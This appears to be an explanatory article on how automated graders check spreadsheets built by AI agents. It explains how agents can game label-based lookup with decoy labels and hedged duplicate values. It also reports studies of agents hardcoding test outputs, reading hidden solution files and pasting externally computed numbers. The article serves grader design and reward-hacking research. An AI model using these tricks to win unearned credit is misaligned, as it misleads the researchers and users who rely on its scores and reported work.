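# Decoy labels and duplicate values in spreadsheet grading: how label lookup is fooled and how to prevent it

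## How a grader finds a number in an unfamiliar workbook

In automated spreadsheet grading, a program scores spreadsheet files that an AI agent has built. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools to read source files, run code and save a finished spreadsheet. Researchers and companies use these graders to train models and compare them on benchmarks. Many of the tasks come from finance, where an agent may have to forecast a company's profits and work out what its owners would receive in a sale. The grader must then check one or more numbers in a file whose layout nobody specified beforehand.

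One common-sense method, label-anchored lookup, is to search the file for a label such as "Exit equity value" and read the number beside it. This takes little computation and works on most layouts. But the agent wrote both the label and the number, so it can put the right label beside a number that no calculation in the file produced, or offer several different numbers in the hope that one is right. How well either trick works depends on small choices in how the lookup is implemented, which most users of a grader never see.

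### Workbooks, formulas and cached values

Invent with Python's *Excel Spreadsheets* explains the basic terms for beginners. An Excel file is a workbook, which contains one or more sheets. Each sheet has lettered columns and numbered rows, and the box where a column meets a row is a cell. D14 is the cell in column D, row 14. A cell can hold text, a number or a formula, which begins with an equals sign and computes a value from other cells.

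Suppose that a firm plans to buy a company and sell it again some years later, and that an agent has to work out what the shares will be worth at that later sale, the "exit". One honest workbook might contain these rows, with money in millions of dollars:

| Row | Column B | Column C | Column D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Exit EBITDA | USD m | 80 |
| 12 | Exit multiple | x | 8.0 |
| 13 | Net debt at exit | USD m | 227.4 |
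| 14 | Exit equity value | USD m | =D11*D12-D13 |

EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is a common measure of operating profit. Buyers often price a company at a multiple of its EBITDA. Here EBITDA is 80 and the multiple is 8.0, so the whole business is worth 80 × 8.0 = 640. Lenders have first claim on that sum, so subtracting the net debt leaves 640 − 227.4 = 412.6 for the shareholders. The grader compares the agent's answer with this number, called the expected value.

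After Excel calculates the sheet, the file stores both the formula in D14 and its last calculated result, called the cached value. A grader written in Python will often read the file with openpyxl, a library for Excel files. Depending on a setting, openpyxl returns either the formula or "the value stored the last time Excel read the sheet", but it can't calculate the formula itself. If an agent also writes its workbook with openpyxl and nobody opens the file in Excel afterwards, D14 contains a correct formula but no cached value, so a grader reading the cached value gets a blank.

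This technicality changes what agents do. *SkillSpec* (2026) prints revised instructions for a GPT-5.4 agent on SpreadsheetBench, a widely used test of spreadsheet editing. The instructions warn that openpyxl stores only the formula's text, and tell the agent to reproduce the logic in Python and write the resulting number into the cell. This advice is sensible on a benchmark that reads cached values, but it replaces formulas with hardcoded values, which are numbers typed where a formula should do the calculating. A grader can remove this incentive to hardcode by recalculating the file in Excel before reading it, as *SheetAlign* (2026) does for its final evaluation.

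### From a score to a training reward

If a grader is used only to rank models, its mistakes produce wrong scores on a leaderboard, but if it is used in training, they affect what the model learns. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system for training an agent with a grader. The agent works on a spreadsheet over many turns until it finishes or reaches a step limit. Excel then recalculates the file, and a checking program compares specified cells with those in a correct workbook. The reward is 1 if all of those cells match and 0 otherwise, including when the attempt produces no valid output.

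The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the choices in the two passing attempts more likely, regardless of how the right number got into the cell, and those in the other six less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a frozen earlier version.

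Training tends to strengthen whatever habits accompany a passing score, good or bad. Over 60 training steps, Chi and colleagues' small model went from 19.3% to 23.4% on SpreadsheetBench. Its average number of turns per task also fell, from roughly 20 to about 11, although the reward scored only the contents of the final cells.

### Why a fixed address fails

The simplest grader would look in a fixed cell, such as D14. This works when the task specifies the answer cells, as in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), but an agent that starts from an empty file has no reason to choose that cell or any particular sheet name. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) matches cells exactly when the agent fills in a supplied template and uses a rubric when the agent builds the workbook from scratch.

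In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed formulas, charts and other objects from real workbooks and asked models to put them back. Among 1,858 failed attempts under the tersest instructions, 26.2% put the result in the wrong place, 11.6% produced something of the right shape with wrong values, and in the remaining 62.3% the object was effectively missing. These figures cover charts and pivot tables as well as numbers, and a misplaced result may be wrong in other ways too, so they do not measure how many correct answers a grader would miss by checking a fixed address. Still, some misplacements are hard to call mistakes, because the short instructions can leave out the location. In one example, the detailed instruction names cells D2 to D7 for a column of body-mass figures, while the short version asks only for a chart of age against BMI.

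Large financial models make the problem worse. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) sets 101 financial tasks in which agents design the workbook themselves. One task requires agents to build a company model that runs daily for ten years (3,653 days) and to answer 130 questions, and two competent analysts would lay out that workbook differently.

But they would probably both write a label next to each important result. Uniyal and colleagues had to remove such labels along with the formulas when they prepared their tasks, because a cell reading "Total" beside a sum reveals what the missing formula did. Label-anchored lookup relies on the same habit to get from a label to its number. However, the file format contains no link between the words in B14 and the formula in D14, and the same words can appear in any number of other cells.

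### The lookup in five steps

A minimal version of the lookup fits in a dozen lines:

```
function grade(workbook, label, expected, tolerance):
    wanted = normalise(label)                          # step 1
    for each sheet, in tab order:                      # step 2
        for each text cell, row by row, left to right:
            found = normalise(cell.text)
            if similarity(found, wanted) >= threshold: # step 3
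                x = first number to the right of cell  # step 4
                if x exists:
                    margin = tolerance * |expected|
                    return |x - expected| <= margin    # step 5
    return FAIL
```

Stoneware's *Excel automation* documents a working example of the same idea, a Python class called ExcelReader, with a sample application to records from aluminium precipitation experiments. ExcelReader was built to extract data, not to grade it, so nobody filling in those sheets gains by misleading it. Its settings still correspond closely to the decisions a grader's author has to make.

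Normalising the text (step 1) means removing differences that should not matter, such as capital letters, stray spaces or a colon at the end. ExcelReader has an option to ignore spaces; *AIDABench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark with its own spreadsheet grader, trims text and aligns columns by their names. Whoever writes the grader must decide how much to remove. Deleting anything in brackets helps with "Exit equity value (USD m)", but it also makes "Exit equity value (base case)" and "Exit equity value (downside case)" identical, even though the two should have different values.

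Step 2 is the scan. Its author chooses which sheets to include, whether to include hidden ones, and in what order to visit them. ExcelReader avoids part of this choice because the caller gives it a single sheet and can limit the search to one row or column. A grader facing an unfamiliar workbook seldom knows where to look, so it must search everything, and the agent decides the order of the tabs. The author must also choose whether to stop at the first match, as the pseudocode does, or collect every candidate cell, meaning every cell that the lookup could read as the answer, and apply a rule to the whole set. ExcelReader's search function returns one location, and its documentation gives no rule for a label that occurs twice.

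The third decision is how close a label must come to the expected wording. ExcelReader takes a similarity threshold between 0 and 1, where 1 demands an exact match. Lowering the threshold allows agents to phrase labels differently, but it can also admit labels for the wrong quantity, because labels with similar spelling can differ in meaning. Python's standard library includes a similarity ratio based on matching runs of characters. "Equity value at exit", which is the right quantity in another word order, scores 0.65 against "exit equity value". "Exit enterprise value", which is the 640 before debt, scores 0.68, so any threshold that accepts the first label also accepts the second. An author who wants to admit paraphrases needs a list of accepted wordings or a method that compares meanings.

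Then the lookup has to move from the label to a number. ExcelReader's caller specifies a direction (top, bottom, left or right) and how many cells to skip. In the table above, reading one cell to the right of B14 yields the text "USD m", while skipping one cell yields the number 412.6. The layout can vary, and in Poeltl and colleagues' grading, the judge has to accept units placed anywhere from one to three cells away from their figures. Taking the first number to the right, at any distance, gets past the units column but can return the wrong year. If a row labelled "Exit equity value" shows the result of selling in each of five successive years, the first number belongs to the earliest sale, and the task may have asked for the one at the far end. The author must also decide whether a number stored as text counts. The grader in *scBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, tries to convert text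 into a number and fails the field if it can't, so it would accept "412.6" as a number but reject "412.6m".

Last comes the comparison. Tolerance is how far a value may lie from the expected value and still pass. *SpatialBench* (2025), another biology benchmark, gives the two usual forms, where x is the agent's value, x* the expected value and ε the permitted error:

- absolute: |x − x*| ≤ ε
- relative: |x − x*| / |x*| ≤ ε

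A relative tolerance of 1% permits an error of 4.126 on 412.6, so values from about 408.5 to 416.7 pass. A relative tolerance doesn't work when the expected value is zero, as it would be here if the net debt were exactly 640.

Published graders set very different margins. Chi and colleagues round both numbers to two decimals and then require equality. *AIDABench* allows deviations of one part in a million. *SpatialBench* bases its absolute tolerances on the spread that reasonable choices of method would produce, and its sample configuration allows 50 either way on a count of 1,374,915, or about 0.004%. That principle carries over to finance better than any particular figure. An agent that rounds net debt to 227 gets 413.0, which a 1% tolerance accepts and two-decimal equality rejects. But 1% also accepts 410.0, the result of misreading net debt as 230. Because net debt is a fixed deduction,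 an error in the value of the business is a larger percentage of what is left for shareholders. A 1% tolerance on 412.6 is 4.126, which is only 0.64% of the 640 business value, so it is stricter about the exit multiple than it looks. A workbook in thousands of dollars would show a correct 412,600 and still fail, because no percentage tolerance can correct for a difference in units.

### False passes, false rejections and reward hacking

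A false rejection occurs when a grader refuses credit to a workbook that did the task. Examples are the workbook in thousands and a sound model whose author wrote "Equity value at exit" when the grader accepted only the exact label. A false pass is credit given to a workbook that did not do the task. The agent that misread the debt as 230 gets one by luck, without any trickery. Plausible errors of this kind are common in valuation, where, as Poeltl and colleagues point out, leaving out a step still produces a reasonable-looking number. If the agent had left out the debt entirely, it would have reported 640, which looks plausible but falls well outside the tolerance.

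Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. Suppose the task asks for a model in which a reader can change the exit multiple and see the equity value move. An agent estimates the answer outside the workbook, types 412 into a cell, writes "Exit equity value" to its left and leaves the rest of the model unfinished. The lookup finds the label, reads 412 and passes it. Like the misread debt, this is a false pass, but here the agent can repeat it on the next task. If this attempt is the only one of eight to pass, GRPO treats it as the best of the group and makes the choices that led to it more likely.

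## How decoy labels and duplicate values earn credit

Label-anchored lookup lets the agent control which number appears beside the label and how many such numbers there are, and the agent can exploit either.

The agent that typed 412 into an unfinished workbook was using a decoy label, which is a copy of the expected label beside a number that the workbook's model did not produce. The grader still compares that number with the expected value, so this only works if the agent already has a number within tolerance. The agent then gets credit without building a model that produces the number.

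Hedging means writing several different candidate values in the hope that the grader accepts one of them. For example, an agent might build three calculations with working formulas, be unable to tell which one the task requires, and give all three results the same label. Whether this earns credit depends on how the grader treats repeated labels. A lookup that stops at the first match reads only one of the three values, while a lookup that searches every candidate cell for the expected value will find it if any of the three is correct.

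A grader has to find out where a number came from to catch a decoy label, and has to notice the other answers in the spreadsheet to catch a hedge.

Agents have reason to hedge on finance tasks because wrong answers often come from misunderstanding the task, not from bad arithmetic. Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the attempts that failed their accuracy check to misread instructions and another 28% to poor professional judgement. One question asked for the cash-flow movement in shareholders' paid-in capital, which was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the total balance of 933.6 million. An agent unsure which figure was wanted could write both under one label, which takes far fewer entries than covering a range of possible values.

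### Six workbooks

The six workbooks below are responses to the task from the previous section. Exit EBITDA is 80, the exit multiple is 8.0, and net debt at exit is 227.4, so the expected exit equity value is 412.6. The third column lists the numbers a lookup for "Exit equity value" would find, in the order it would reach them.

| Workbook | Contents | Values beside the label | Did the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
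| A | One model with one label and a live formula | 412.6 | Yes |
| B | The same as A, plus a summary cell linked to the model's result | 412.6, 412.6 | Yes |
| C | Three scenarios with different exit multiples, all under the same label | 412.6, 332.6, 492.6 | Yes |
| D | A typed 412.6 on the first sheet, and a model on a later sheet that deducts the wrong debt | 412.6, 455.0 | No |
| E | Three live formulas that treat the debt in three ways | 455.0, 412.6, 640.0 | No |
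| F | A typed 412.6 and no model | 412.6 | No |

In workbook C, the base case uses the multiple of 8 that the task specifies, and the lookup reaches it first. The downside case uses 7, which gives 80 × 7 − 227.4 = 332.6, and the upside case uses 9, which gives 492.6.

Workbook D contains a real model, but it deducts the wrong net debt. It uses 185.0, the figure from when the firm bought the company, instead of the 227.4 outstanding at the sale, and so arrives at 640 − 185.0 = 455.0. The typed 412.6 on the first sheet is a decoy label, and anyone who opened the file would see two different answers. Workbook F also has a decoy label, but nothing else in the workbook contradicts it.

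Workbook E is a hedge. The first of its three formulas deducts the debt at entry, the second deducts the debt at exit, and the third deducts no debt. Excel calculates all three correctly, but only the second gives the exit equity value.

The minimal lookup in the previous section checks only the first number it finds, so it passes every workbook here except E. Small layout changes would reverse some of those results. E would pass if the agent had put its second formula first, and C, an honest workbook, would fail if its downside case had come first.

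### Where a correct typed number comes from

Workbooks D and F both contain a correct 412.6 that no formula in the file produced. The agent must have got it somewhere else.

Typed values most commonly come from a calculation outside the workbook. Agents usually have Python available and can work out the answer there before they write anything to a cell. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a predecessor of MBABench-2.0, describes a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows in which the agent, Anthropic's Claude running through its web page, filled the output columns with numbers it had calculated elsewhere. The numbers were correct, as typed values in the study's agent-built workbooks usually were, so a grader that compared only values would not have noticed that the sheet contained no simulation.

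Even a correct typed answer is a problem because it won't update when a senior analyst changes the assumptions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this reason in their instructions to agents building company valuations in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*. Raising the exit multiple in workbook A from 8 to 9 changes the answer to 492.6, but workbook F has no multiple to raise, so its answer stays at 412.6. Poeltl and colleagues reject typed numerical answers even when they are correct, because nobody can tell from the workbook whether the agent calculated the result there or copied it from another program. They do allow typed text answers such as "Yes".

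An agent may also find the answer in the files that come with the task. The documented examples come from programming and text games, so they are only analogies for spreadsheet work. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that recovered the official fix for a bug from the project's version history, or copied a working implementation from a leftover build folder. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), agents opened the file of test cases and wrote code that returned the listed outputs without computing them. Some did not need the file because the problem statement contained a worked example with its answer. The spreadsheet equivalents would be an old version of the model left in the task folder, or a presentation that mentions an equity value of 412.6.

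It is debatable whether opening such a file should count as a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted hidden solution files in text games such as Wordle and counted any reading of them as a hack, because the agent was retrieving an answer it should have computed. Across twelve models, the share of runs in which the model opened the file ranged from 0% to 56.3%. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* uses a more lenient definition, which allows an agent to look at the tests as long as it does not tamper with them or build their answers into its code. The lenient definition suits spreadsheet work better, because an analyst is supposed to read everything in the folder, including the inputs. If the folder also contains the answer, the person who assembled it made the first mistake by including it.

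To avoid that mistake, Lu and colleagues removed analysts' forecasts from the input files, marked the gap as withheld, and scanned the finished prompts to confirm that they contained none of the reference valuations. Public benchmarks are harder to protect. Poeltl and colleagues publish their model solutions with the tasks, which lets other researchers check the work, but an agent with web access could in principle look them up. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, has the same problem with public test suites, so it adds versions with altered inputs, whose correct outputs the agent cannot have seen.

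An agent can also earn credit by guessing. A guess at the exit equity value is unlikely to land within a 1% tolerance unless the agent has narrowed the range with rough arithmetic. A guess is much more likely to be right when one answer is far more common than the rest. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, the agent writes a program to compute the layout of web pages. A program that always output the most common display setting would get that setting right for most elements, so the grader gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. A spreadsheet task that asks, for example, in how many years a company breaches its loan terms has the same weakness, because the answer will often be zero.

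### Why honest workbooks repeat a label

A grader can't solve the problem of duplicates by rejecting every repeated label, because repetition is also normal in professional work. Lu and colleagues assembled 1,001 valuation workbooks that practising analysts had built for commercial use. Of these, 35% valued the company by more than one method, 31% contained a sensitivity grid that a program could read (a table showing how the result changes with the assumptions), and 54% had at least one of these features. These figures don't measure how often labels repeat, but every valuation method ends in a value for the company or its shares, so an analyst who uses three methods has three places to write that label.

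Agents' instructions also encourage repetition. Lu and colleagues ask for a workbook of eleven named sheets, beginning with a cover, and for a final share price that is "clearly labeled and easy to find". The natural response is to calculate the price on the valuation sheet and link to it from the cover, as in workbook B. One of their agents did this when valuing the retailer TJX. Its workbook failed 13 of its 22 strict checks, but for a different reason. Some label cells turned into error messages when the file recalculated, so the checking code could no longer find the rows it needed.

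Accounting also requires some duplicates. A company's closing cash appears at the bottom of its cash flow statement and again on its balance sheet, and the two must agree. Lu and colleagues test for that agreement, so an agent that removed one figure to avoid duplication would lose marks.

A workbook like C can also come from good practice. When a task involves several scenarios, Poeltl and colleagues' marking scheme includes a criterion for a summary that compares them, which has to show the same result more than once. A good analyst may give those results the same label. It's common to build one block of rows, copy it for each scenario and write "Downside", "Base" or "Upside" above each copy. The matching row labels help a reader compare the blocks, but only the heading, several rows higher up, shows which scenario each block covers.

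A lookup that reads only a label and the number beside it misses that heading. In both C and E, it finds three different values under one label, one of which is 412.6. Checking for formulas doesn't help either, because all six cells contain live ones. A person would tell the workbooks apart by looking at what changes between the blocks. In C it is the exit multiple, which can legitimately vary, and each result is the correct equity value for its scenario. Two of the three labels in E are false, because the definition of equity value changes while the assumptions stay the same.

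Workbooks B and D look alike for a different reason. Each has 412.6 beside the label on its first sheet and a second number beside the label further on. If the grader reads cached values, B's link to the model and D's typed number both appear as 412.6. The grader can tell them apart by reading the formulas or by checking the second number, which equals the first in B but not in D. For the same reason, A and F are identical to a grader that reads only cached values. Recalculating the file first, as Chi and colleagues do, does not expose F, because recalculation updates formulas but not typed numbers.

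### What the file cannot show about intent

An agent might well produce D, E or F to fool a grader, but each could also come about innocently. The agent behind D might have finished a correct model, typed the result into a summary sheet for presentation, and then broken the debt row in a later edit. E might be three drafts that nobody deleted. F is what an agent would produce if it followed the advice in *SkillSpec* to calculate in Python and write the number into the cell, and did nothing else. Conversely, workbook C could come from an agent that had no idea whether the multiple should be 7, 8 or 9, so it wrote all three and added scenario headings.

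A wrong formula can also produce a correct value by luck. The agent's model for one of Yen and colleagues' tasks had such a flaw, with no deception involved. Its formula for the last twelve months' EBITDA added up the wrong four quarters, but neighbouring quarters were so similar that the final answers still came out right.

The agent's trajectory, the record of what it did, would settle the question. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories from benchmarks of coding and other computer work. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent got full credit without showing the ability the task was meant to test. They call it a violation only if the trajectory also shows a specific trick, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. They don't require separate proof of a knowing choice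 when an act is deceptive in itself, but typing a number into a summary sheet is probably too ordinary to qualify.

People disagree even when they have the whole record. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, two of its authors independently sorted 39 trajectories into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, and they agreed on 31 (79.5%). Someone with only the finished workbook has much less evidence. The paper acknowledges this limit in one of its two detection methods, whose verdict reflects what is in the submitted work and "not the process that produced it".

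A spreadsheet grader that never sees the trajectory therefore cannot punish dishonesty. It can try to refuse credit to workbooks in which the task was not done, and for that it doesn't matter whether the label next to the 455.0 in workbook D is a deliberate decoy or was left there by accident.

### Documented cases in spreadsheet environments

A few literature and web searches in October 2026 found no published case of an agent using a decoy label or a hedge against a spreadsheet grader. The searches did not go through system cards (the safety and capability reports that AI companies publish with new models) or reports from firms that build training environments. A case may well exist in those sources or in a company's private records.

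The closest published example is the trading simulation with the pasted results. As in workbook F, correct numbers replaced a calculation, and comparing values could not detect the difference. But Yen and colleagues do not present it as an attempt to fool a lookup. The numbers were in the columns the task required, and the agent may simply have found Python easier than Excel formulas.

Poeltl and colleagues report something closer to a decoy label. Their agents often include a master check, a single cell that shows "OK" if all of the workbook's internal tests pass. In dozens of workbooks, that cell could show "OK" while some of the tests were broken. One agent, built on xAI's Grok 4.6, wrote a formula that counted the cells showing "FAIL" and returned "OK" if there were none. A test that had crashed showed an error message instead of "FAIL", so the formula didn't count it. A grader that searched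 for the master check's label and read the neighbouring cell would have accepted the "OK" even though a test had crashed. This appears to be an ordinary programming mistake, and it illustrates how a label can be misleading without anyone intending it.

Some faults lie entirely with the grader. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for agents that operate computers, found that its automatically written scoring code sometimes gave points just because a file existed. In the paper's example, a file called report.xlsx earns 0.3 points whatever it contains, so even an empty workbook with no labels would earn them. The project now scans for such code and rejects it before it reaches training.

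The way published spreadsheet graders work helps explain the lack of direct cases. Chi and colleagues compare a specified region of cells, and Poeltl and colleagues read the answers from a designated sheet of questions. With either grader, an extra "Exit equity value" elsewhere in the file would gain the agent nothing. Lu and colleagues' code does find some rows by their labels. But the best-documented training environment, Chi and colleagues', does not, so experience with it is weak evidence about how agents would behave under a grader that does.

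## The case for taking one match by a fixed rule

The simplest way to handle a repeated label is to pick one match by a rule chosen in advance and ignore the others. The minimal lookup uses the first-match rule, which grades the first candidate cell in the search order. A grader could instead take the last match, the nearest, the one whose label is most similar to the expected wording, or one at random.

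The best argument for such a rule is that honest workbooks often repeat labels. Workbook B shows its answer in the model and again in a summary, and a grader that takes one match passes it whichever copy it reads. Taking one match also limits the credit a hedge can get, because the grader reads only one of its values. Unless the choice is random, the same file gets the same score every time. A researcher who wants to know why a workbook failed can check the one cell that the grader read.

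Speed is a weaker argument. Stopping at the first match avoids scanning the remaining sheets, but that scan takes very little time compared with the agent's many turns building the workbook.

### Precedents in Excel and Selenium

Spreadsheet users already rely on first-match lookups. Excel's MATCH, when set to look for exact matches, finds the first value equal to the one sought, and the list can be in any order, according to Microsoft's *MATCH function*. The newer XLOOKUP works the same way by default. As Microsoft's *XLOOKUP function* explains, the user can also make it search backwards from the last item. Suppose the three scenarios in workbook C are stacked down one sheet, with labels in column B and values in column D. Then the formula

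`=XLOOKUP("Exit equity value", B:B, D:D)`

returns the base case's 412.6, and the same formula with the reverse setting returns the upside case's 492.6. In neither case does Excel warn the user that there were other matches.

Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers from code, has the same default. Many searches match several elements on a page, and its "find element" command returns the first, according to Selenium's *Finding web elements*. The Chinese version of Selenium's documentation gives an example with a list of vegetables followed by a list of fruits, each containing an item of the class "tomatoes". A search for that class returns the item in the vegetable list, because that list comes first.

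These precedents show that taking the first match is a workable default when the person searching knows the material. Someone who writes an XLOOKUP formula can usually see the table and notice a wrong result, but a grader's author has never seen the workbook, and the agent that arranged it is rewarded according to what the lookup finds.

### First, last and random choice on the six workbooks

The table shows the results of applying three of the rules to the example workbooks, with the values in the order given earlier. For random choice, it shows the chance of a pass when every candidate cell is equally likely.

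| Workbook | Did the task? | First match | Last match | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one live answer | Yes | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| B: answer and linked summary | Yes | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| C: three scenarios | Yes | Pass | Fail | 33% |
| D: typed answer, wrong model | No | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| E: three treatments of debt | No | Fail | Fail | 33% |
| F: typed answer, no model | No | Pass | Pass | 100% |

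First-match grades all three honest workbooks correctly, but it wrongly passes D, where it never reaches the model's 455.0, and F, which has no other match. It rejects E only because the formula that deducts the wrong debt comes first.

Last-match also judges four of the six correctly, but a different four, since it catches D and wrongly rejects C. No rule that reads a single value can catch F, because F's only value is the correct one.

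C's pass depends on the order of its scenarios, just as E's failure does. Analysts often put the downside case first, the base case second and the upside case third. With that layout, first-match reads 332.6, last-match reads 492.6, and both reject a legitimate workbook whose base case is correct.

### What "first" depends on

Whatever scan the grader's author chooses, the agent can influence which match comes first by reordering sheets, changing the layout within them or using hidden sheets.

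Sheet order is the easiest to exploit because an agent can add a sheet at the front of a workbook with one line of code, and whatever it writes there comes before the rest of the model. Honest agents also put a sheet at the front when they add a cover sheet.

Within a sheet, the result can depend on whether the grader scans by row or by column, and neither order is more correct. Suppose workbook D has everything on one sheet, with the decoy label in F3 and the model's own label in B14. A row-by-row scan reaches F3 first, reads the typed 412.6 and passes the workbook, while a column-by-column scan reaches B14 first, reads 455.0 and fails it.

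A Python program that reads every sheet will normally include hidden ones, so a decoy on a hidden first sheet could earn credit even though a person who opened the file would see only the faulty model. Skipping hidden sheets prevents this, but the agent can still hide a row or column, or write the decoy in white text on a white background. The grader would have to check for each of these separately.

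The grader's author could tell agents which match counts, for example by stating in the task that the grader reads the first one. An honest agent could then put its base case first, which would solve the problem with workbook C. But a dishonest agent would also learn where to put its decoy.

### How graders of text answers choose

Graders of written answers have faced a similar problem for longer. A model solving a mathematics problem may state several answers before its final one, and the program that extracts the answer has to choose one. Evidence from text applies to spreadsheets only by analogy, but the extraction rules are public and researchers have tested some of them.

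In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) copied nine extractors from six public code repositories and recorded what each one reads. The "box" in the table is the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, which many math prompts ask the model to put around its final answer. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Extractor | What it reads |
|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code; Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box |
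| simple-evals, multiple choice | The first "Answer: X", where X is a letter from A to D |
| simple-evals, mathematics | The text after the first "Answer:", to the end of the line |
| lm-evaluation-harness and verl, strict GSM8K rules | The first number after "####" |
| lm-evaluation-harness and verl, flexible GSM8K rules | The last number |
| Qwen2.5-Math, on most benchmarks | A set closing phrase; failing that, the last box, the last "the answer is", the last "final answer is", and finally the last number |

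Four of the nine extractors take the first match, four take the last, and one works through a list of fallbacks, so there is evidently no standard rule. Lyu applied the extractors to identical outputs to measure how much a model's accuracy improved after training. The largest and smallest improvements differed by a median of 15 percentage points. For one pair of models on 500 science questions, the reported improvement ranged from −1.8 to +30.6 points. This spread shows that a score can depend heavily on an extraction rule that readers seldom see, but it does not measure the effect of first-match against last-match, because most of it comes from where the extractors look rather than how they choose among several answers.

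Lyu's own extractor for multiple-choice questions looks for an answer in six kinds of place, in this order:

1. a letter alone in a box
2. a letter in a box, formatted as text
3. a letter after "answer is"
4. a letter after "Answer:"
5. a line containing only a letter
6. a letter after "option" or "choice"

The extractor looks for answer formats in order of preference, stops at the first one that occurs anywhere in the response, and takes the last example of it. If it finds none, it marks the answer wrong. To check the extractor, Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses without seeing its results. Where the extractor had found a letter, the models agreed with it 98.6% of the time. But the order of preference can override a correction. If a model puts B in a box and then writes "no, the answer is C", the extractor returns B.

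*Probing Memes in LLMs* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the rule according to how reliably the surrounding text marks the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the extractor first looks for a letter after the word "Answer" and takes the last one if there are several. If that fails, it looks for weaker signs, such as curly brackets or the asterisks that mark bold text, but accepts a letter found this way only if there is exactly one. As a last resort, it accepts a response that is only a letter.

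This idea transfers well to spreadsheets. A grader could take the first match when a label has exactly the expected wording, but accept a similar label only if there is just one. Honestly repeating the exact label would then do no harm, and the grader would not have to choose between "Equity value at exit" and "Exit enterprise value". This rule would not stop decoys, because an agent can label a decoy with the exact wording from the task.

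Fallbacks to unlabelled numbers are riskier, but the evidence on them is mixed. For mathematics problems, Peng and colleagues use the Math-Verify library, which takes an explicit final answer if there is one and otherwise falls back on any number or expression in the text. They checked the results by hand and found no case where the library picked up something other than the model's answer. In a pilot, Lyu tested an extractor with loose patterns and found that it read an answer into 10.0% of one model's responses that stated none. A financial workbook contains hundreds of numbers that are not the answer, so a grader that fell back on unlabelled cells would probably do worse than either.

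### Why the last answer suits text better than workbooks

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, take the last box when a response contains several, explaining that a model may revise its answer. A language model cannot delete what it has already written, so a corrected answer appears after the original, and the last box normally holds the model's final answer.

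The same paper provides some evidence that a crude version of the rule does little harm. The researchers asked models to find the first mistake in their own reasoning and put the step number in a box. Only 47.4% of responses followed the format cleanly, and for the rest the program used fallbacks such as taking the last whole number. The models went back far enough to remove the error in 65.1% of the cleanly formatted cases, and in 62.6% when the fallback cases were included.

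The argument is weaker for a workbook because the positions of two different answers do not show which was written later. An agent may build the last sheet first, or return to row 5 after finishing row 200. It can also correct a mistake by overwriting the cell, which removes the old answer.

If anything, the usual layout of a workbook makes the first match the better choice. The valuation workbooks that Lu and colleagues requested begin with a cover, and a reader would expect the headline answer near the front. The last match might be in a table of alternative assumptions at the back.

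### Nearest and most similar match

The nearest-match rule needs a definition of "near". One version takes the label and number that are closest together, which can favour a decoy. In the honest layout shown earlier, a units column separates "Exit equity value" from its number, so the number is two cells away. The rule would instead choose a typed number directly beside its label, because it is only one cell away.

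A better version looks for the match nearest to another piece of text, such as the heading "Base case". In workbook C, this would find the 412.6 wherever the base case came among the cases, provided the grader measured down from the heading into the block below it. But the agent writes both the heading and the label, so it can put "Base case" above a decoy.

Choosing the most similar label helps when a workbook contains both the exact label and a similar one for a different quantity. If the grader is looking for "Exit equity value" and the workbook also contains "Exit enterprise value", it picks the exact match, even with a loose similarity threshold. The rule fails when the correct label is a paraphrase. Python's similarity ratio ranks "Exit enterprise value" above "Equity value at exit", so the grader would read the enterprise value, 640, and reject a correct workbook.

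It also penalises careful labelling. An analyst who writes "Exit equity value (base case)" scores only 0.74 because of the extra words, while a decoy with the bare label scores 1. In the six example workbooks, all the labels are identical, so every candidate ties and the grader still has to choose the first, the last or a random one.

### What random choice changes

If the grader picks a match at random, the agent gains nothing by putting the right number in a particular place. An agent with the hedge in workbook E has a one-in-three chance of passing however it arranges its formulas. But the agent still controls the number of candidates. In workbook D, the decoy and the faulty model each supply one value, so the chance of a pass is 50%. If the agent typed 412.6 beside nine copies of the label, the chance would rise to 90%.

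The method also adds noise to the training reward. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group produce workbook C. Each has a one-in-three chance of passing, so between two and three pass on average. If three pass, those three score above the group's average and the other five below it, although the workbooks are identical. The chance that all eight get the same reward is about 4%, so in roughly 96% of such groups, training would strengthen some choices and weaken others for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

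Much of this noise would average out over enough tasks, but the penalty on honest scenarios would remain. Workbook C would still earn a third as much as workbook A on average, the same as the hedge in E, so training would give agents a reason to leave the scenarios out or change their labels.

A grader can make random choice repeatable by deriving the random number from the file's contents. The same file then always gets the same score, but two workbooks that differ only in a comment could still get different scores. The grader could instead award the average score over all possible choices, which would always give C 0.33 and D 0.5. However, calculating that average requires reading every candidate cell, including the conflicting 455.0 in workbook D that taking one match was supposed to let the grader ignore.

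## The case for requiring a single answer cell

A grader that takes one of several matches is choosing the agent's answer using only labels and positions. It can instead give credit only if the agent has left a single cell that could be the answer. This leaves the choice to the agent, which built the workbook and should be able to identify the number the task asked for.

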